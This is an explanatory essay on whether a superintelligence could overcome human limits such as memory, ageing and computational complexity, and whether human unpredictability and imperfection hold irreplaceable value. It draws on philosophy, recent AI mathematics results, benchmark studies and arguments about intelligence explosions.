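# Superintelligence, Human Limits, and the Value of Unpredictability and Imperfection

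## What the two claims say

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks people care about. No such system exists yet, but much has already been written about two questions it raises. The first, about ability, is whether a far more capable mind could escape some or all human limits, such as forgetting, tiring, misjudging others, failing to foresee next month's weather, and dying. The second, about worth, is whether something in the human condition, including its surprises, mistakes and useless hobbies, has a value that greater intelligence could not make up for.

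The factual claim is that a superintelligence would remove the limits people live under. The value claim is that some human limits and traits are valuable in a way that no amount of intelligence could replace. Mathematics, physics and computer science are relevant to the factual claim but cannot settle the value claim, because someone could know exactly what a superintelligence can do and still wonder whether a life without mistakes would be a good one.

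Chess already shows the gap between the two claims. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that grandmasters lost the ability to beat chess engines decades ago, but the value of playing chess is still an open question. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) accepts that machines will soon be better than people at almost everything, but holds that people still have an advantage because a machine without a central nervous system could never feel. These positions are consistent, but the worth the paper assigns to people depends on a second factual claim, about what machines can feel. If a machine could feel, people would lose that advantage. A value claim that doesn't depend on such facts would have to hold even then.

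### How capable a superintelligence would be

The definition above follows a demanding one from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines "artificial general intelligence" as a system roughly level with the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" as one that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts across virtually all domains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, does not count as superintelligence because its superhuman skill covers a single game.

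Genewein and colleagues point out that it is awkward to compare a superintelligence with people, because people keep improving their tools. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then handing it the task. They therefore limit the humans to the technology and textbooks of 2010, and imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, this means doing better in about one year than the group does with 200,000 person-years of skilled labour.

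This bar rests on an older and more general idea of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number for how well things are going. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps guessing one head averages 18 cents a round, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two heads averages 81 cents.

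An agent's general score is its average reward across every such game that a computer could run, with more weight given to games that have a short description. Nobody can compute this score, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "more intelligent" means. The scale has no natural stopping point at the human level. It counts only reward, so an agent gets full credit for excelling at a pointless game, whether or not it feels anything.

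A high score is therefore not evidence for or against the value claim. It also leaves much of the factual claim unsettled, because a system that outperforms 20,000 experts could still face some of the same limits they do. Genewein and colleagues describe their superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list limits of physics and logic that would also apply to it.

### Surpassing people and enhancing them

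In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling such machines superhuman. She argues that the word means "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. A cheetah outruns every human, but nobody calls it superhuman. She criticizes defining superhuman AI by the number of tasks on which it outperforms people, because she thinks this reduces a person to a device for completing tasks.

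Part of her case assumes that present AI systems have no inner life, which others dispute, but the distinction between surpassing people and radically enhancing them doesn't depend on that assumption. A machine surpasses people when it does something better than they can, which may leave every person unchanged. Radical enhancement changes people by raising their capacities far beyond anything humans have had so far. A pocket calculator surpasses us at multiplication, while an implant that let its owner multiply ten-digit numbers at a glance would be an enhancement, though a fairly modest one.

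The claim that "a superintelligence would remove human limits" is ambiguous. It may mean that the machine lacks these limits, or that people will lose them, perhaps with the machine's help. The value claim applies differently to each. If the machine surpasses us but leaves us unchanged, people can carry on as before. Vallor takes her examples from the philosopher Albert Borgmann: the microwave did not end home cooking, which now has more prestige than it had in the late twentieth century, and the treadmill did not stop people running outdoors. These are cultural observations without supporting data, and they concern activities that people can easily keep up. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software is less able to carry on as before. When people's own limits are removed, they can lose the option of carrying on as before altogether, because someone with a rebuilt memory has no old one to return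 to.

### Contingent, universal and constitutive limits

Most people can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. *Less is More* (2025) attributes this limit to the brain's tightly limited energy supply, a constraint that a computer in a data centre doesn't share. Memory span is a contingent limit, meaning that it comes from human bodies, brains or circumstances and another kind of mind could lack it. Memory tests were once considered a hallmark of human intelligence, as Legg and Hutter remark, but they are trivial for machines.

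Contingent limits can still greatly affect what people are like. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limited time, computation and communication shaped human minds. He uses these limits to explain why we learn quickly from little data, break problems into parts, and accumulate culture over generations. If he is right, removing one of these limits would also change the rest of the mind.

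A universal limit is one that logic, computation or physics sets for every possible mind. The standard example is the halting problem. No program, however fast or however much memory it has, can tell for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many other results in computer science are weaker than they sound because they are worst-case bounds, which apply to the hardest instances of a problem but may not apply to typical ones. Even when a problem cannot be solved exactly, very good approximate solutions may exist. Chess engines, for example, cannot search every line of play but still beat the best human players.

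People also need some limits for the sake of something else. A chess bishop, for example, moves only along diagonals. A player who pushes one straight up the board is no longer playing chess, so the move is no stronger. In *Constitutive Rules*, the philosopher John Searle distinguishes rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that create one. Table manners regulate eating, which existed before them, whereas chess would not exist without its rules. By extension, a constitutive limit is one without which some good could not exist.

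"Contingent" and "universal" describe who could escape a limit, while "constitutive" describes what would be lost if someone did, so a limit can be both constitutive and contingent. The rule that bishops move diagonally is an easy case because people made it up. It is much harder to say whether courage, love or discovery depends on death, weakness or ignorance the way chess depends on its rules, and much of the dispute over the value claim is about that question.

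### Why neither claim settles the other

Knowing that a greater mind could remove a limit does not tell us whether the limit is worth keeping. If it did, one cell in each row of this table would be empty.

| | Worth keeping | Not worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| **A greater mind could remove it** | Having to cover the distance on one's own legs, for a runner who owns a car | Losing a telephone number halfway through dialling it |
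| **No mind could remove it** | The impossibility of provably perfect chess, which keeps the game open | The halting problem, which rules out a complete check for endless loops in software |

The chess entry is the most open to dispute. Chess is finite, so a perfect player is logically possible, but Genewein and colleagues judge the tree of possible games too large for even very advanced computers to search exhaustively. Whether people are better off with this limit is also open to doubt. Noughts and crosses loses its charm for anyone who has worked out that good play always ends in a draw, but draughts kept its players after a research team solved it by computer in 2007. If a reader rejects the chess example, one other universal limit that people are better off with is enough to show that the two claims are independent.

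In practice, the two claims do connect at one point. Only the limits in the top row involve a choice. Nobody has to decide whether to keep the halting problem, but a society able to abolish forgetting or ageing would have to decide whether to do so.

### Unpredictability, imperfection and impracticality

Someone or something is unpredictable when a particular observer, with particular information, cannot forecast what they or it will do. A waiter may be unable to predict a man's order when the man's wife easily could. The claim that people are unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is forecasting and what they know. Predictability also depends on how far ahead the observer is looking. The prediction horizon is the time after which errors in measuring the present make a forecast useless, and beyond it even a forecaster with an excellent model cannot predict the weather.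 Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. The religions of the year 2500 are an example, but a roulette spin is not, because gamblers know its probabilities.

Randomness is different from unpredictability. The Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard summarises one mathematical account on which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. The digits of pi have a short description, but people who don't recognise them can't predict what comes next. Anyone with a copy of a printed table of random digits can predict each digit perfectly, even though the table has no short description. Icard also distinguishes randomness from chance, since a chance process can produce something orderly, such as a long run of heads.

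Freedom does not require unpredictability either. A friend who always keeps her promises acts freely even though she surprises no one, and a muscle spasm can be unpredictable without being an exercise of freedom. Originality requires novelty that is good for something, so random typing is not original. Error is also different from unpredictability. Many human mistakes are regular enough for advertisers to rely on them, and the best move in a chess game often surprises the spectators. Chess engines make surprising moves too, so unpredictability is not unique to people. If it has a special value in people, that value must come from more than surprise.

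Imperfection means falling short of a stated standard through error, weakness, vulnerability or mortality. The standard has to be named here too, since death counts as an imperfection only if an endless life would have been better. Impracticality means pursuing something that does not efficiently serve any further goal. Praise of the human touch often combines the two, but something can easily have one without the other. A wobbly kitchen table is imperfect but practical, while a flawless matchstick cathedral that took ten years to build is impractical. Showing that mistakes are valuable therefore does not show that impractical projects are, or the reverse.

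### Instrumental, final and irreplaceable value

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A wedding ring has it because it shows strangers that its wearer is married and a pawnbroker will lend money on it, though any similar gold ring would serve. The owner may also treasure the ring apart from its uses, which gives it final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Philosophers often call this "intrinsic" value, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains, that word also suggests value that comes from a thing's internal properties, and this ring matters because of its history.

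A thief might take the ring and the insurer might supply an exact copy, or a copy in finer gold. If the owner has still lost something, the ring had irreplaceable value, which is value that is lost when an object is exchanged for an equally good or better substitute. Not everything with final value is irreplaceable. Christopher Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, describes a diamond ring that was not a gift. Its owner values it as an end, but a jeweller can replace it because she may refuse an artificial stone and yet accept any other natural diamond.

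A sceptic will reply that the wedding ring matters only because it produces warm memories. Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, suggests checking how people would trade. If the sceptic were right, the owner should gladly swap the ring for anything that produced more warmth, and should have nothing to regret. Most owners would refuse, and regretting a swap seems reasonable. Some people even keep a dead spouse's ring knowing that it makes them sadder. Fletcher doubts that any argument conclusively refutes the sceptic, who can always propose another benefit but must explain the regret again each time.

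These differences determine how much the value claim asserts. If human variety is valuable only because varied groups come up with more ideas, a superintelligence that came up with even more would be an adequate replacement, and the claim would fail. The claim requires a value that would remain even if something else served the same purpose better and, in its strongest form, even if a perfect copy were available. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, also considers who has reason to protect an irreplaceable thing. A child's drawing on the refrigerator is irreplaceable to a parent, and other people have reason to protect it only for the parent's sake, whereas a great work of art gives everyone a reason to preserve it. If human fallibility is precious in the way the drawing is, a mind with no attachment to people could correctly regard it as worthless in itself.

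## Which human limits greater intelligence could remove

The argument that a superintelligence would remove human limits has three premises: many of these limits are accidents of biology, digital minds lack them, and such minds could also remove them from people through medicine or radical enhancement. The third premise needs the most support, because a machine with perfect memory does not by itself improve human memory.

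The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the first premise by arguing that humans built a technological civilisation because we were the first species able to, not because we are especially well suited to it. Earlier hominids with somewhat weaker minds lived for hundreds of thousands of years without founding a city. If the first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation did so quickly on an evolutionary timescale, then humans probably have close to the minimum intelligence required. Bostrom's argument may underrate culture, since our ability to learn from one another may have mattered more than individual intelligence. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible.

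### What digital minds lack

Genewein and colleagues base the second premise solely on the fact that engineers have the complete description of an AI system, which any digital computer with enough power can run. Six advantages follow from this, and all of them grow as computers improve.

Current language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, already lack some human limits. They can process several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Extra hardware can also speed up their reasoning by running each step faster or following many lines of thought at once.

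The other three have no close human counterpart. A system can move to a new computer when the old one wears out. Its owners can copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned. Each human surgeon needs more than a decade of training, but copies of a single trained digital surgeon could work in every hospital. Copies can also pool their experience by averaging the numerical adjustments each makes as it learns, so what one copy learns in the morning could reach all the others by the afternoon.

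Death would matter much less to such a mind if someone could restore it from a backup. The number of such minds that could run at once would matter more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. At those prices, owners could run millions of systems, even if each one got no better than a human expert. It is still an open question how much better a million near-identical experts would think than one.

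Losing a limit may also mean losing an ability that depended on it. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other because they take in and pass on information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such models, and so may not form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of our abstractions anyway, but nobody yet knows whether it gives them enough.

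### Lifting limits from people

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes microscopic robots that repair the body from inside and connect the brain to outside computers. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world that has solved its practical problems, including ageing and disease, and asks what would be left for people to do. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, preventing or curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

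Biology gives these hopes some support. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so no law of nature makes a large mammal wear out at 80. But even a limit that evolution could have avoided may be impossible to remove from someone who already has it. A whale's body is suited to a long life from the start, whereas a doctor has to treat a patient who is already 60. Similarly, an engineer can design a computer that never forgets, but adding that ability to a grown brain without disturbing the person is probably much harder. Genewein and colleagues say that even AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing or upload human brains.

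### What the record shows

Mathematics has provided the strongest evidence so far that AI can go beyond what people have managed. As recently as mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in the field was matching the best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have since solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and finds no precedent in the history of science. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

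On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. About 63% of the results solve their problem in full, and another 27% settle special cases. For comparison, an older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle three or four problems on a list of 500 in a year. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

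Leech and colleagues point out that most of OpenAI's 372 results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which suggests that AI doesn't succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, a task that takes more patience than insight. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. The model had about 4,000 problems to try, and more than nine in ten remained unsolved.

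These results are less informative about the third premise. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372, though he expects uses to appear once mathematicians understand the new ideas. That will take human time, unless people leave the understanding to machines as well. For now, a proof can add to mathematical knowledge before any person understands it.

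AI models' record on easy tasks is less impressive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen. By that standard the five averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

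This doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody measured how consistently they could do so. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen questions that at least one model had got wrong. The types of mistakes are more informative than the totals, and they show that digital minds have limits of their own, even if they lack many of ours. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and counting objects, which people found easy, was among the tasks the models did worst on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

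Copying makes this worse. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed a question once, it usually failed it every time. Different models also shared weaknesses. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few errors on the other three. Twenty thousand copies of one system may all make the same mistake, whereas human experts will make different mistakes and can correct one another.

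### The limits that remain

Even a system with none of these flaws would face universal limits. Genewein and colleagues sort these limits into six kinds, which the table below lists with examples.

| Kind of limit | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing outruns light, and space and energy cap how much a computer can store and how fast it can work | A question sent from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars |
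| Real time | Nobody can simulate some processes precisely enough, so finding out what happens means waiting | An economy's response to a new tax |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy put some arrangements of matter out of reach, and building the others takes time | A chip factory, which takes years to build |
| Ignorance and control | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control | The weather, where chaos magnifies small errors |
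| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation | Provably perfect chess |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, and some truths have no proof within a given formal system | The halting problem |

Some of these limits are so distant that they hardly constrain anyone. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release heat, but the minimum at room temperature is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Another bound, Bremermann's limit, allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The limits of real time and physical manipulation matter much sooner, because they already affect every laboratory and building site. Complexity is the most disputed limit, and the writer Ramez Naam has used it to argue against the idea of runaway machine intelligence.

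Genewein and colleagues warn that the table barely helps to predict which concrete feats are possible, so it isn't a list of things a superintelligence could never do. In chess, for example, Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, counts about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Checking every game is therefore impossible, but chess engines beat every human without doing so.

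A useful negative result must show that a task is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution. Researchers have few such results for the tasks people care about. It may even be impossible to know in advance how good an approximation will be. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with data compression. Every text has a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and any shorter program can produce only a degraded version. There is no general way to find out how degraded it will be except by running the programs, starting with the shortest. Compressing data well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, so the same uncertainty applies to AI systems.

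So the table is little help in judging whether anyone could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. It doesn't rule these feats out, but it doesn't show that they are achievable either, because something that breaks no law of physics may still be too difficult for anyone to do.

### When more thinking stops helping

Amodei's essay offers a more practical way to judge such hopes. Economists ask what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

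Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to reach patients (the figures here are invented for simplicity). Scientists spend four of those years designing it, planning trials and analysing results, and the other six waiting for patients' bodies to respond. An AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years, saving more than three and a half years. One that was a hundred times as fast would save about four more months, and an infinitely fast one would save only about two weeks beyond that.

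That calculation treats the six years of waiting as fixed, but an AI might shorten them. They may consist of three consecutive two-year trials, in which the first two drugs fail. An AI that picked the right drug at the start would save four years, far more than it could by speeding up the paperwork. It might also discover a substance in the blood that shows within months whether a treatment is working. Amodei expects this to happen widely. He thinks other factors will at first limit what intelligence can achieve, but that greater intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around them, though never around physical laws.

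Ageing is a hard case for this strategy. The direct way to show that a drug lets people live to 120 is to wait until some of them do. A blood test might replace the wait, but researchers would first need good evidence that the test predicts how long people live, which could itself take decades to collect. Animal experiments and better models of the body would help, but how far they could replace the wait is one of the main uncertainties in Amodei's forecast. The Marginal Revolution post predicts slower progress than Amodei does for a different reason, which is that it expects more delay from human imperfections, laws and institutions. A drug that works still needs volunteers for its trials, approval from a regulator and patients willing to take it.

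Waiting also affects how fast intelligence could grow. If an AI can build a better AI, and so on, progress might keep accelerating. Researchers often model this by making the rate of improvement proportional to current capability raised to some power. A power of one gives exponential growth, like compound interest. With any higher power, capability becomes infinite on a definite date, although few if any researchers expect that to happen literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such models leave out how long each round of improvement takes. If building a successor always took three months, there would be only four rounds a year, so capability could become enormous but never infinite in a finite time. To reach infinity, as in the steepest models, the length of each round would have to shrink towards zero, which is hard if a round involves long experiments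 or new chips.

Ord's point is about how fast the growth happens, and it leaves open how far the growth goes. He expects something to stop it, but allows that it may level off many orders of magnitude above where it began. A limit that delays a cure by twenty years matters a great deal to people who are ill now, but it does not rule out the cure.

### Are people already universal learners?

Some thinkers deny that a superintelligence could differ from us in kind. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. One version of the argument starts from computers. A basic laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, one step at a time, writing down whatever is too much to remember. On this view, people crossed the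 only threshold when they became general learners, so a greater mind would be faster but could not have thoughts that we are unable to have.

The condition "given enough time and memory" is the problem. The fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to match one second of that work. Calling the result reachable in principle makes little practical difference, because no one would live long enough to reach it.

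Paper doesn't fully make up for a small working memory either, because however much is written down, the reader can still think about only a few items together. Someone could carry out a chess engine's calculations by hand and beat a grandmaster without knowing why the winning move was good. The argument from computers therefore shows only that people can follow any procedure, not that they can understand it. And if being able to follow any program were enough to make something a universal learner, a laptop from 1995 would be one too.

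Defenders can reply that people invent new concepts as well as follow steps. A single concept can cover many facts, as "gravity" covers both falling apples and the moon's orbit, and nobody has identified an idea that people could never grasp this way. But people differ greatly in how much they manage to learn in a lifetime, and anyone who believes in a single threshold has to say where it falls. The more defensible conclusion is that human understanding has no known limit in principle but a low one in practice. That would help the case for enhancement, because if people lack only time and memory, longer lives and larger memories would be enough to raise the practical limit.

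### Diminishing returns

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, makes a broader case against an all-powerful superintelligence. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but argues that most human decisions concern people, markets and societies, where reliable information soon runs out. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when burglaries are likely, but no system can use them to predict who will commit a particular burglary and exactly when. Heylighen draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that nobody can remove, so even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts.

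If a biased coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, a forecaster who knows only that can do no better than guess heads every time and be right 70% of the time. A child can reach that score, and a superintelligence with the same information can't beat it. With a high-speed camera trained on the coin, the superintelligence might do much better. The best possible accuracy therefore depends on what a forecaster can observe as well as on how well it thinks.

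Heylighen argues that better observations take work in the physical world. Reflection cannot give a system facts that are not already in its data, and he thinks the best way to collect new ones is for people to work with AI, robots and instruments. He adds that AI agents still did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions in 2026. Genewein and colleagues raise a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could have reasoned its way to general relativity. But no single person in 1650 could have done so either. It took a whole society more than two centuries of observation and argument, so the fair comparison is with a large group of AI systems that have their own telescopes and laboratories.

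The case for diminishing returns is strongest for forecasting single events, but removing many human limits doesn't require such forecasts. Health workers eradicated smallpox without knowing who would catch it next, because a vaccine protects people whether or not anyone can predict their exposure. A treatment that slowed ageing would also work without such predictions.

Limits also don't have to be near the human level. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), grants that intelligence is not one simple quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But human minds have many limits too, and people still reached the moon and far surpassed chimpanzees. This shows that one limited mind can greatly surpass another, but it doesn't show how far AI will surpass us. That will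 vary by task. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful opponent. In mathematics, the results of 2026 suggest that people had been working far below the limit of what is possible.

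## Computational complexity as a limit on every mind

The firmest limits are theorems, because neither faster hardware nor a cleverer mind can overturn a proof. Computer science has several theorems about what no machine can do, but it has far more conjectures, which researchers believe mainly because nobody has disproved them. Much of the argument that computation would limit a superintelligence rests on these conjectures. In October 2026, work by AI models refuted three of the best known.

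### The halting problem

A program could search for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and stop as soon as it finds some. It would never stop, but nobody knew this for certain until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. A general method for telling which programs stop would have determined mechanically whether this one does.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If a program called Checker could do this, someone could use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. It then does the opposite, looping for ever if Checker reports "stops" and stopping if Checker reports "runs for ever". When Contrary is run on its own text,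 it therefore does the opposite of what Checker reports, so Checker cannot always be correct.

The halting problem is a universal limit because Turing's proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or intelligence. But he ruled out only a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Engineers often prove that a particular piece of software will. A greater mind could settle many cases that people can't, but not all of them.

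The Busy Beaver problem shows how quickly the cases become unmanageable. Turing's proof used a very simple kind of computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and has a fixed number of internal states. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops by running it from a blank tape for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can therefore compute BB(n) for every n.

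Researchers confirmed only in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Jeffrey Ketchersid, working with Claude agents, has since shown that BB(10) exceeds Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

Most practical problems can be solved by some method, and the difficulty is how long it takes. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one that quickly. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid takes a minute, but completing it may take an evening. Most researchers believe that some problems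 in NP are not in P (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. In one version, a host has n possible guests and a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes". A guest list meets a condition if at least one part is true. The problem is to find out whether any guest list meets every condition. Checking one list is easy, but there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so each extra guest doubles the number. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 3-SAT is "NP-complete", which means a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

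A computer that tests a billion guest lists a second can get through every list for 46 guests in a day. One that is a million times faster can handle only 66 guests, because each added guest doubles the number of lists and a million is roughly 2²⁰. Another millionfold improvement would add 20 more guests. The gain is much larger when the work grows more slowly with the size of the problem, as the table shows.

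| Steps for a problem of size n | What a machine a million times faster can handle in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | A problem a million times larger |
| n² | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | A problem 100 times larger |
| 1.618ⁿ (a 3-SAT method from 1985) | About 29 more variables |
| 2ⁿ (trying everything) | About 20 more variables |

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam used this kind of arithmetic in two essays arguing that a godlike machine intelligence would not appear suddenly. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes both at length in a reply, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the system. He thinks the same is probably true of designing minds, so that a mind of intelligence 2 would be more than twice as hard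 to create as a mind of intelligence 1. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, he calculates, an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as capable as itself.

The 70% figure is the square root of two, divided by two. An AI with twice the team's ability does twice the work in a given time. Under a square law, that produces a mind only 1.41 times as capable as the one the team could produce in that time. If the team's level is 1, the AI's successor would be 70% as capable as the AI, at 1.41 against 2, only if the team could produce a mind exactly as capable as itself. But Naam has already supposed that the team built a mind at level 2. If that took the team a year, the AI would in a year build a mind at level 2 × 1.41, or 2.83, which is 41% more capable than the AI rather than 30% less.

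Later generations would gain less. The next levels are 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a ceiling of 4. Naam's second essay begins with a level-1 designer that can build a level-2 mind, and it describes this pattern, in which almost any non-linear difficulty makes growth level off.

Even this ceiling depends on every generation having the same amount of time and starting its design from scratch. If each generation instead improves the design it inherits, capability grows at a steady pace and never levels off. Under the square law, level 2 takes 4 units of work and level 3 takes 9, so a level-2 mind needs 5 more units of work to reach level 3, which it finishes in 2.5 units of time. A level-3 mind needs 2.3 units of time to reach level 4, and a level-10 mind needs 2.1 to reach level 11.

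So a square law would count against an intelligence explosion in an afternoon, which was Naam's main target, but it wouldn't by itself limit how capable machines could become. His calculations also leave out new hardware, as he acknowledges. Nobody has shown that designing minds follows a square law, and complexity theory can't be applied directly to "design a mind twice as capable" because it deals with exactly defined families of problems, such as 3-SAT with n variables.

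### Testing the argument step by step

Branwen turns the general worry into an argument with eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
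5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so will all of them together.
8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore make little difference.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, casts doubt on the first two. The best methods with a guarantee for every case take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 85,900 cities, that number has more than 25,000 digits, yet researchers have found the optimal route for a set of that size. The 2ⁿ figure is a worst-case bound, and real maps are rarely the worst case. 3-SAT behaves similarly, and engineers routinely check software with programs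 that solve formulas of this kind.

Settling for a nearly perfect answer helps even more. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. On a 1,000-kilometre journey, that would be a detour of less than 500 metres, which would add about half a minute. Eliminating it might take an astronomical amount of computing.

Worst-case thinking is more appropriate when someone makes a problem hard on purpose. A good encryption scheme should be hard to break for nearly every key, and adding 20 binary digits to the key cancels out a millionfold increase in the speed of an attacker who tries every key. Complexity may therefore protect a secret from a superintelligence, although nobody has proved that the codes in use are hard to break. But an attacker may not need to break the code. Branwen describes how the US National Security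 Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped cables and stolen keys.

Engineers change problems in more ordinary ways too. A warehouse robot that is worse than a person at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. DeepMind did the same with protein folding, one of Naam's examples of exponential difficulty. Simulating how a chain of atoms folds takes a great deal of computation, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures to predict the final shape of many proteins directly. It did not solve the hardest cases a theorist could construct, but biologists rarely need solutions to those cases.

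Branwen disputes the third premise on the grounds that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, meaning differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Specialised chips and careful programming can make the same method run thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can also acquire more machines. The strength of this objection depends on which row of the table above applies. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, the third premise is correct, and a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more variables. Under the square law in Naam's example, the same speed-up makes it possible to solve a problem 32 times larger, which is more than a slight gain.

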